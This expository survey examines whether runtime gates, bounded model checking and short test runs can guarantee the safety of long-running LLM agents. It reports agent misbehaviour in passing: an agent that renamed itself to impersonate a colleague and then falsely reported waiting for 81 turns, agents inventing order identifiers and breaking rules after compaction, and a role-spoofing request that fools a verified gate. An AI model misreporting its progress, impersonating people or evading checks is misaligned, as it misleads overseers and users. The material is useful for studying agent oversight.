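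A fixed workflow passes the check because its edges rule out some orders of steps and the surrounding software enforces those edges. Without the edges, the check still correctly reports that nothing prevents the violation.

Some libraries let the workflow change while the agent runs. Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier result may not hold for the new graph, so the new graph needs its own check. That check has to start from the agent's current position and the automaton's current state. If the agent has already read a private file and the new graph contains no read, a check from the beginning passes even though the agent can still send what it read.

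### Why a one-step check can cover a run of any length

An engineer can also enforce the order of actions with a gate that checks each action before it runs. The flag gate, which remembers any private read permanently and then blocks every send, is one example, and its induction works for any safety rule. Let m be the gate's memory. Before each action, the gate uses m to decide whether the action would break the rule. If so, it blocks the action. Otherwise it lets the action run and updates m. The statement to prove for every n is

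> P(n): after n actions, the rule is unbroken and m correctly records everything about the past that the rule depends on.

P(0) holds if the gate's memory m starts out correct, because nothing has happened yet. Now suppose P(n) holds. The gate checks the next action using a correct memory and blocks it if it would break the rule. The rule therefore remains unbroken, and m is correct again after the update, so P(n + 1) holds. By induction, P(n) holds for every n. The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps or on how the model chooses its actions.

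The argument holds only if the gate keeps a record of the relevant past and checks every action. The gate with the eight-entry log fails the first requirement from its ninth action on. An agent with a command line that the gate doesn't monitor breaks the second. The gate must also update its record before it checks another action. If an agent requests a read and a send at the same moment and the gate checks both with no read on record, it allows both.

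The information a gate must store depends on the rule. If a finite automaton can check the rule, the gate only needs to store the automaton's current state. For "after each read, no send until a person approves", that state is one true/false value, which a read sets to true and an approval sets to false. For a spending limit, the gate must store the running total.

If a safety rule meets both requirements, checking each action at run time guarantees the rule for runs of any length. Dantas and colleagues write that systems of this kind give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees, but that limit applies only to foresight, since the gate can't check actions that the model hasn't yet proposed.

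Their survey describes two systems of this kind. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules that trigger on particular actions, and takes milliseconds per rule. According to the survey, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household robots. The shortfall for coding agents suggests that some unsafe code didn't match any rule.

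Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues (2025), enforces rules earlier, while the model is writing a tool call. It translates rules about the order of actions into logic, and a solver excludes any next token that would lead to a forbidden call. On retail and airline tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%, because it made a permitted call instead of refusing.

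A gate is a program and can contain mistakes, but an engineer can prove its code correct in advance. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the gate's decision function from a request in ordinary language. It also writes a contract stating what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its answer. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the language model tries again.

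The proof covers the function but not the values it receives. At run time, a second language-model call reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. One benchmark that Miculicich and colleagues used covers access to hospital databases, where each user role may see only some of the data. Suppose a billing clerk writes "as the attending physician, I need the lab results", and the language model fills in the role "physician". The function then allows the request, which is correct for the arguments it received. In the induction, this is a case where the gate's information was wrong before the check began.

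### What a one-step check cannot give

**Foresight.** A gate that checks one action at a time can let the agent reach a state with no permitted way out, as the two-step shield did with the cart. Suppose an agent that maintains a database must bring it back online within three actions of taking it offline, but may do so only after copying, converting and testing the data, which takes three actions.

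| Action | What the agent does | What the gate finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | take the database offline | breaks neither rule |
| 2 | copy the data | breaks neither rule |
| 3 | convert the data | breaks neither rule |
| 4 | test the data, or bring the database back | testing misses the deadline, and bringing it back skips the test |

The gate can halt the agent at action 4. This technically meets a deadline counted in actions, but it leaves the database offline. A gate that searched four actions ahead would have refused the first action.

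**Liveness.** Blocking actions can't ensure that an agent completes its task. After a private read, the flag gate refuses every send, so an agent asked to email a summary of the file can retry forever without breaking the rule. The survey cites one study in which agents rarely completed tasks both safely and correctly even though a monitor blocked most unsafe actions.

A deadline doesn't always help, because the gate controls only the agent. One rule in *AgentVerify* requires a person to confirm a critical action within k steps. Its monitor records the deadline when the action occurs and raises an alarm if no confirmation arrives in time. By then the action has already happened, and the monitor can't make the person answer. If the rule instead required confirmation before the action, a gate could enforce it by blocking the action until the person confirms.

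The induction covers only the actions that the gate detects and classifies correctly. If a tool sends a notification email as an unrecorded side effect, the gate classifies the call as other work, and the proof does not cover the email.

### Why "run this script" is not one step

The largest gap of this kind comes from agents that write and run code. The gate checks one tool call, "run this script", but the script may open a thousand files and contact a dozen servers. The script's text doesn't show how many steps it will take, because its loops may depend on data it hasn't read yet.

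One remedy is to move the gate down a level, so that it checks every file access and network connection while the script runs. Another is to check the script in advance with a bounded model checker for software, such as CBMC, which is widely used for C programs. The checker replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and gives the result to a solver. The number of copies is called the unwinding bound.

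Suppose a script counts the files in a folder as it goes through them and uploads every file after the 64th. With an unwinding bound of 64, the solver finds no upload. To test whether 64 is enough, the checker can add an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy of the loop body, which states that the loop has finished. If the solver finds a run in which the loop would continue, the bound is too small for a complete proof. If no such run exists, the proof covers every run of the script.

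| Unwinding bound | Folder of at most 50 files | Folder of any size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | no upload, but the assertion fails | no upload, but the assertion fails |
| 50 | no upload, and the assertion holds | no upload, but the assertion fails |
| 64 | no upload, and the assertion holds | no upload, but the assertion fails |
| 65 | no upload, and the assertion holds | upload found |

If the unwinding assertion holds, the bound is a completeness threshold for this program. Without the assertion, the checker ignores longer runs, and the verdict "no upload" looks the same in both columns at 64. If nothing limits the number of files, the assertion fails at every bound, and a proof that covers all runs needs a loop invariant instead.

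In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use language models to apply such checkers to code with no written specification. Their system, BMC-Agent, works on one function at a time. A language model proposes the function's contract and chooses the unwinding bound, and a solver does the checking. On 27 benchmark programs in C, with a bound of 64, it proved 18 of the 20 safe programs and found the bug in all seven faulty ones, the same results as CBMC alone. On 29 faulty Linux driver programs, it found 18 of the bugs, while CBMC found 10.

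Sun and colleagues claim only that their clean verdicts hold within the unwinding bound, and they don't mention unwinding assertions. The benchmark programs have known answers, so a clean verdict on a faulty program would show up as a mistake. When an agent has just written a script, there is no known answer to check against, and the verdict wouldn't show whether the model had chosen too small a bound.

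Whether a function passes verification also depends on its contract. In one of their examples, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. The first contract required only that the address not be null, and the solver found a run that read past the end of the data. The language model then tightened the contract to require four readable bytes, and the function passed.

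Tightening a function's contract always removes the counterexample, even if the function has a bug. The system therefore uses the solver to check whether any caller in the code available to it could violate the new condition. This check doesn't cover callers outside that code, such as an agent that passes in text from a stranger's web page.

The checks also take time. BMC-Agent averaged 85 seconds per function, including its attempts to reproduce each suspected bug, on a small operating system written largely by language models. That is acceptable for a library, but an agent that writes a new script every minute would spend most of its time waiting for checks.

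### Errors in translating the rules

All of these checks compare the agent with a formal rule that someone has to write. Language models can help, but they are much better at getting the form right than the meaning. Planetarium, a benchmark published in 2025, tests translations from ordinary language into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for the starting situation and goal of a planning task. Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o wrote valid notation 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues report these last two figures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would score.

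For linear temporal logic, the survey cites nl2spec, a 2023 tool whose translations were right 44.4% of the time without help and 86.11% of the time when a person could correct the model's reading of parts of the sentence. These results and those for planning problems come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that temporal logic is easier to translate. Even the higher rate is low for a system with many rules, because if each of ten rules has an independent 86% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 22%.

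A plan written in ordinary language also needs translating. Ramani and colleagues (2025) had language models turn plans into state machines and rules, then checked the state machines against the rules. GPT-5 reached a combined accuracy score of 96.3% at deciding whether a plan fitted its specification, but according to the survey, nobody verified that the state machines had the same meaning as the plans.

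Checking that a formula is well formed can't catch these mistakes. *AgentVerify* includes a translator that looks for keywords such as "never" and "within 5 steps" and picks one of 23 rule templates. All of its formulas were well formed, but in about a fifth of the test cases, the right template wasn't among its five best guesses. Miculicich and colleagues have the language model list the ambiguities in a request and ask the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading and proves the code correct under that reading.

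People make such mistakes as well. One of the policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote is called "deploy requires approval", but its formula only requires an approval between one deployment and the next. An agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it. If the automaton works as the paper's diagram describes, so does an agent that deploys once and never asks for approval. A checker would therefore correctly prove that the formula holds for an agent that deploys without prior approval, even though the policy's name forbids this.

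Dantas and colleagues also used GRADE, a scale from medical research, to rate the evidence behind nine main claims in the field. Seven got the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the Planetarium percentages, the speed of the workflow checks and the 100% compliance that AgentSpec and Agent-C achieved. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

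The ratings apply to measurements, so they don't weaken the induction argument for gates or the search over pairs. They do bear on how often a real gate receives every action and a real rule expresses what its author intended. One reviewer chose the studies for the survey, and when three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten relevant papers that the original search had missed.

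## What short runs show about long ones

Where no proof is available, testers run the agent many times on short tasks, count how often it breaks a rule, and extrapolate to longer tasks. Suppose an agent completes 300 short test runs, picked at random from the kind of work it will do, without breaking the rule. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of such runs would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such runs is at most about 1%.

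Suppose a real task consists of 50 segments, each about as long as a test run. If the chance of failure in each segment is at most 1%, whatever happened before it, the agent gets through two segments with probability at least 0.99² and through all 50 with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The chance that the task fails could therefore be as high as about 39.5%.

| Segments in the task | Probability of failure, up to |
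| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar calculation as the textbook picture, in which errors are independent and the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. The calculation above assumes that the 1% limit holds in every segment for an agent that has kept the rule so far, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent.

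To bring the limit for the whole 50-segment task down to 1%, the tester would have to show that each segment fails at most 0.02% of the time, which takes about 15,000 clean tests. But 300 clean runs of the whole task would give the same limit, and they also contain 15,000 segments. Testing segments separately therefore takes the same total amount of testing. The tester can run the segments in parallel, but learns nothing about how one segment affects the next.

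### Probability and confidence

The 1% in this example is an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks the rule. The 95% is a confidence level, which describes how reliable the testing method is. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures. A company that tested 100 agents, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%, should expect about five of them to pass all 300 tests.

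The same 300 clean runs also support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1.5%, with 99% confidence. For a task of 50 segments, this raises the limit on the failure rate from 39.5% to about 54%. The agent is the same in both cases, and the limit is higher only because the tester chose a higher confidence level.

When the transition probabilities are known, a checker can compute exactly how likely a bounded property is to hold, so the result needs no confidence level. An estimate from sampled runs needs both a probability bound and a confidence level, for example "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs of k steps are free of leaks".

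Tuan and Sanyal don't distinguish probability from confidence. In their definition, an agent meets a rule for bound k if a trace of up to k steps keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − δ. But they explain this as the rule holding "with confidence" 1 − δ across all traces of that length. With δ = 0.01, a reader could take that to mean the tester is 99% sure that no trace breaks the rule, when the definition allows up to one trace in a hundred to break it.

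The difference would affect anyone running the check, which Tuan and Sanyal propose but did not run. They suggest using PRISM, which works from known probabilities. But they also compare the method to statistical model checking, which samples runs and so needs a confidence level. Their definition has no variable for a confidence level.

Tuan and Sanyal's deployment rule approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios. Each test suite in their pilot had 30 scenarios, so an agent could fail one and still be approved. If the scenarios were a random sample of real work, one failure in 30 would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 15%. Tuan and Sanyal call the 95% threshold illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached it.

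### Mistakes that grow with T or with T squared

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's actions, has produced limits on how mistakes accumulate. If the program makes mistakes at rate ε in situations that the expert gets into, and at the same rate in every situation it gets into itself, the expected number of mistakes in a run of T steps is at most T × ε.

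If nothing is known about how it behaves after a mistake, the limit is much higher. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, the program then gets everything wrong until the end of the run, so a first mistake at step 1 costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, which grows with T squared. With ε = 1%, the limits are:

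| Steps | Same mistake rate everywhere | No recovery after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 12.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

The linear limit applies if the program was trained or tested in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and its mistake rate there was no higher than ε. The quadratic limit applies if ε was measured only in situations the expert encountered.

Both limits count mistakes, so they don't give the probability that at least one occurs. Until its first mistake, the program is still in situations like the expert's, so the chance of any mistake in 50 steps is at most 39.5% in both columns. If the first mistake already breaks the rule, as a forbidden message would, which column applies doesn't matter. It does matter if the first mistake is harmless in itself but leads to situations where serious violations are more likely.

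Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that the quadratic limit may describe agents whose actions a gate blocks. After a block, the transcript contains a refusal, which may have been rare in training, so the agent may be more likely to make further mistakes. They report that none of the studies they reviewed tested this hypothesis.

An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations without making a mistake, simply because the run has gone on for a long time.

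### States that short runs never produce

The 1% limit can fail badly for the gate with the eight-entry log. Nine-action tests never produce a violation, but a later nine-action stretch can begin after a private read has dropped out of the log, so the agent can send a forbidden message immediately. The measured failure rate is therefore correct only for the first nine actions of a run.

Language-model agents have a similar weakness. When the transcript approaches a size limit, the software around the model usually replaces the older part with a short summary, a step called compaction. Short runs end before this happens. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what compaction does to rules in the transcript. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long series of ordinary tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. The tests covered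 nine rules and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

With the full transcript in view, the agents broke no rule in 189 tests. By the earlier calculation, their failure rate in this condition is at most 1.6%, with 95% confidence. After one compaction, the agents broke rules in 30% of tests with the same requests.

| Model | Full transcript | After one compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
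| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% |

Another language model judged that the summary usually left the rule out. None of the 90 tests where the summary kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 where it didn't. GLM-5.1 did well because its summaries kept the rules. When it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the five company-specific rules 53% of the time.

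The agents mostly followed the rules that their training had also taught them, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations rose by 6 percentage points for four such rules and by 50 points for the five company-specific rules. Chen used very short summaries, which makes the problem worse. Lengthening them from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

The violations disappeared when the software put the rule back into the transcript after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. They also didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserves. In terms of the joined proofs, both measures make the start condition hold at the beginning of each segment.

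Errors can also carry over from one segment to the next without compaction. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. At the median, the error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. A test that stopped halfway and checked only for visible failures would often have passed a run that already contained an error.

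In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and none of the responses corrected it. Claude, a language model, did the annotation. The study includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and some successful runs may have contained similar errors that did no harm.

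Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A test of any ten of those turns would have found only an agent waiting for an answer.

### Violations by length of run

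A tester can check directly whether the failure rate stays constant by measuring the hazard, the probability that an event happens at step t given that it hasn't happened before. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures it for agents that can end an episode with a "claim" at any of 20 steps. Its statistical model gives each step its own baseline hazard, so the estimated rate can rise, fall or stay the same. An agent that hasn't made a claim by step 20 counts as "censored", meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. A bounded proof of 20 steps should be read the same way, because it doesn't cover what happens after step 20.

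*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models follow rules at different points in a conversation, using 4,416 trials. Each model read eight rules at turn 2 while investigating a simulated server fault. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, it had to write a long report that tested all eight. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points.

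Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Of the four models with detailed results for each rule, three obeyed prohibitions less often in later turns. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never violated them at any depth in 363 trials. The rules were about formatting, so the study doesn't show whether compliance with a ban on disclosing passwords would fall at the same rate.

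The number of tokens in the conversation, not the number of turns, predicted violations. Some trials also loaded 20 descriptions of cloud tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Gamage compared these descriptions with neutral text of similar length in two of the models, and their content explained 62% to 100% of the extra violations. Results from a 25-turn test with three tools may therefore be weak evidence about 25 turns with 23 tools.

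Gamage calls the turn at which compliance falls to 50% the "Safe Turn Depth". For Mistral Large 3 it was 10.6 turns, with a confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7. The name is misleading, because an agent at that depth breaks the rule half the time.

Chen's experiments seem to conflict with this, but they don't exclude an effect of length in longer transcripts or other models. GLM-5.1 followed every rule that was still in Chen's long transcript, but that transcript had only 5,900 tokens, less than half the average length of Gamage's conversations at turn 5 with the extra tools loaded. Chen tested this on only one model.

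Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that the direction of the change depends on the model. They gave four models harmful requests together with up to 200,000 tokens of padding:

- GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. At 200,000 tokens the rate had fallen to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its original level according to the main text.
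- GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until the padding approached its maximum input length, when it refused more.

Fewer refusals did not lead to more completed harmful tasks, because Grok 4 Fast also became unable to carry out harmless ones at 200,000 tokens. The inputs were padded with filler text, so the results apply to long inputs, not to long sequences of actions.

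Extrapolating from short runs can also overestimate the risk. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios, in which an attacker talks to an agent, with limits of four and ten turns. Unsafe outcomes rose from 78 scenarios (43.3%) to 89 (49.4%). If the risk per turn had been constant, it would have been about 13%, based on the four-turn result, and about 76% of scenarios would have ended unsafely after ten turns.

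This is probably because the agent is easier to mislead in some scenarios, which go wrong early, while the rest are harder to break. Of the 102 scenarios that were safe with four turns, a net 11 became unsafe with six more. That is about 2% per added turn, though some conversations ended before the limit. The unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80% for scenarios designed to test instability over long runs, but stayed at 62.9% for those testing whether the agent drifts from its objective.

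The kind of task also matters. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's run as a Markov chain in which a violation is a state the run can't leave, like the "leaked" state in the three-state example. Only some categories of task had points of no return, and tasks involving communication or data handling were more prone to violations than technical ones. A failure rate measured on a mixture of tasks can therefore be too low for one kind and too high for another.

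### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing the task

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both safety and success as runs got longer. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings or retail orders for a simulated customer. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, limited to 15 turns, and GLM-4-9B, limited to 30. Each model worked alone, with a planner and a verifier that checked each action for general mistakes, or with a verifier that also had the company's safety rules. The same model played all the roles in a run. Running each of the 165 tasks three times per model and setup gave 2,970 runs.

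A run counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. Changing an order before checking the customer's identity, for example, broke a rule. The table compares the agent alone with the agent plus a verifier that had the safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Verifier | Success by turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 30 | Safe success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
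| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | none | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| | safety rules | 9.3% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | none | 4.1% | 20.3% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| | safety rules | 6.7% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | none | 2.7% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| | safety rules | 3.3% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | none | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
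| | safety rules | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task and design. The highest figure, 5.3%, came from GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed on retail tasks. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this figure as a share of runs.

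The 94% probably excludes the most common violation. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B mostly broke the rules by inventing customer or order identifiers. With the safety verifier, 20.9% of runs ended in unsafe success, compared with 21.2% without it, so the verifier stopped hardly any of these violations. The paper mentions only three safety rejections for this model on retail tasks, which suggests that the 94% is based on few cases.

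The verifier was a language model, unlike the gates for which the induction argument works. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the software let the last one through, but this happened in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result. The larger problem is that the verifier had no reliable record of which identifiers the agent had received. Sah and colleagues recommend building a program that compares each identifier with earlier tool results, which would have had that record.

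Dantas and colleagues list the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The table doesn't support this, since safe success was equal or higher with the safety verifier in every comparison. The designs with a verifier did require more computation, using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The data also provide some evidence on whether blocked agents go on to make more mistakes. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with only rejections succeeded slightly less often, at 18.7%. The 378 runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time, though harder tasks may simply produce more of both.

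More turns helped GLM-4-9B on airline tasks but made little difference elsewhere. In a separate test on retail tasks, Sah and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B between 10 and 80 turns. Its success rate rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30 and then stayed the same, while its rate of safe success remained near zero. But the same model had succeeded on 21.2% of retail tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, which is hard to believe for a gap of that size.

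The evidence is also limited because both models are small, the tasks come from one benchmark, and nobody has replicated the figures. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty, although they cite another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules. By contrast, in Agent-C's tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks when a solver enforced the rules.

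The simulation also affected what counted as success. In one run, the customer didn't want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated database accepted it. A real database might have returned nothing. An environment model can also leave out things the agent can do. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems that the test set-up had assumed were unreachable. In such a case the environment model is wrong, though the proof about that model still holds.

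### Runs that don't stop

A bounded result covers a whole run only if something ends the run within the bound. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that have nothing to stop them. They define an infinite agentic loop as a cycle that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit.

The tool IAL-Scan analyses an agent's code without running it. It builds a graph of the code's loops, including those that agent libraries create implicitly, such as the loop formed when a tool's result goes back to the model. It then looks for cycles that can repeat costly actions or keep adding to the transcript, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output.

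Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 public Python projects. It reported 74 problems, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| How the loop arises | Confirmed cases |
| --- | --- |
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation or evaluation by another agent | 5 |

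All 68 lacked a strong limit. In one NVIDIA example project, an assistant calls the model in a loop with no end condition of its own. If the answer is empty, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and tries again. If the model kept returning empty answers, the loop would continue and the transcript would grow each time.

A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't bound the whole run if an outer loop can call that agent any number of times. If the agent is limited to 10 turns per call and the loop to 10 calls, the run can still last 100 inner turns, so a proof for 10 turns covers only one call.

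The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but the true share is probably higher because the tool detects only loops visible in the code. It misses agents that make no progress for other reasons, such as the one that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner. Hou and colleagues didn't measure how often the loops run on in practice. Most agent libraries offer a limit on turns or iterations, and a developer can prevent endless looping by setting it around the whole loop, though the agent may then stop before it has finished.

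### How long agents' tasks have become

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Wang and colleagues cite an older figure, a doubling about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

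METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell how much longer the horizon is. In June it also published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, but described them as not robust.

These figures measure human working time, not agent steps. A task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent a few long scripts or thousands of small edits. The figures also measure whether the agent finishes the task, not whether it follows any safety rules.

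If each action did one minute of human work, a 16-hour task would take 960 actions, or 32 segments of 30 actions. Existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. After 300 clean tests of 30 actions each, the upper bound on the task's failure probability would be about 27.5%, provided that segments late in the run fail no more often than the ones tested.
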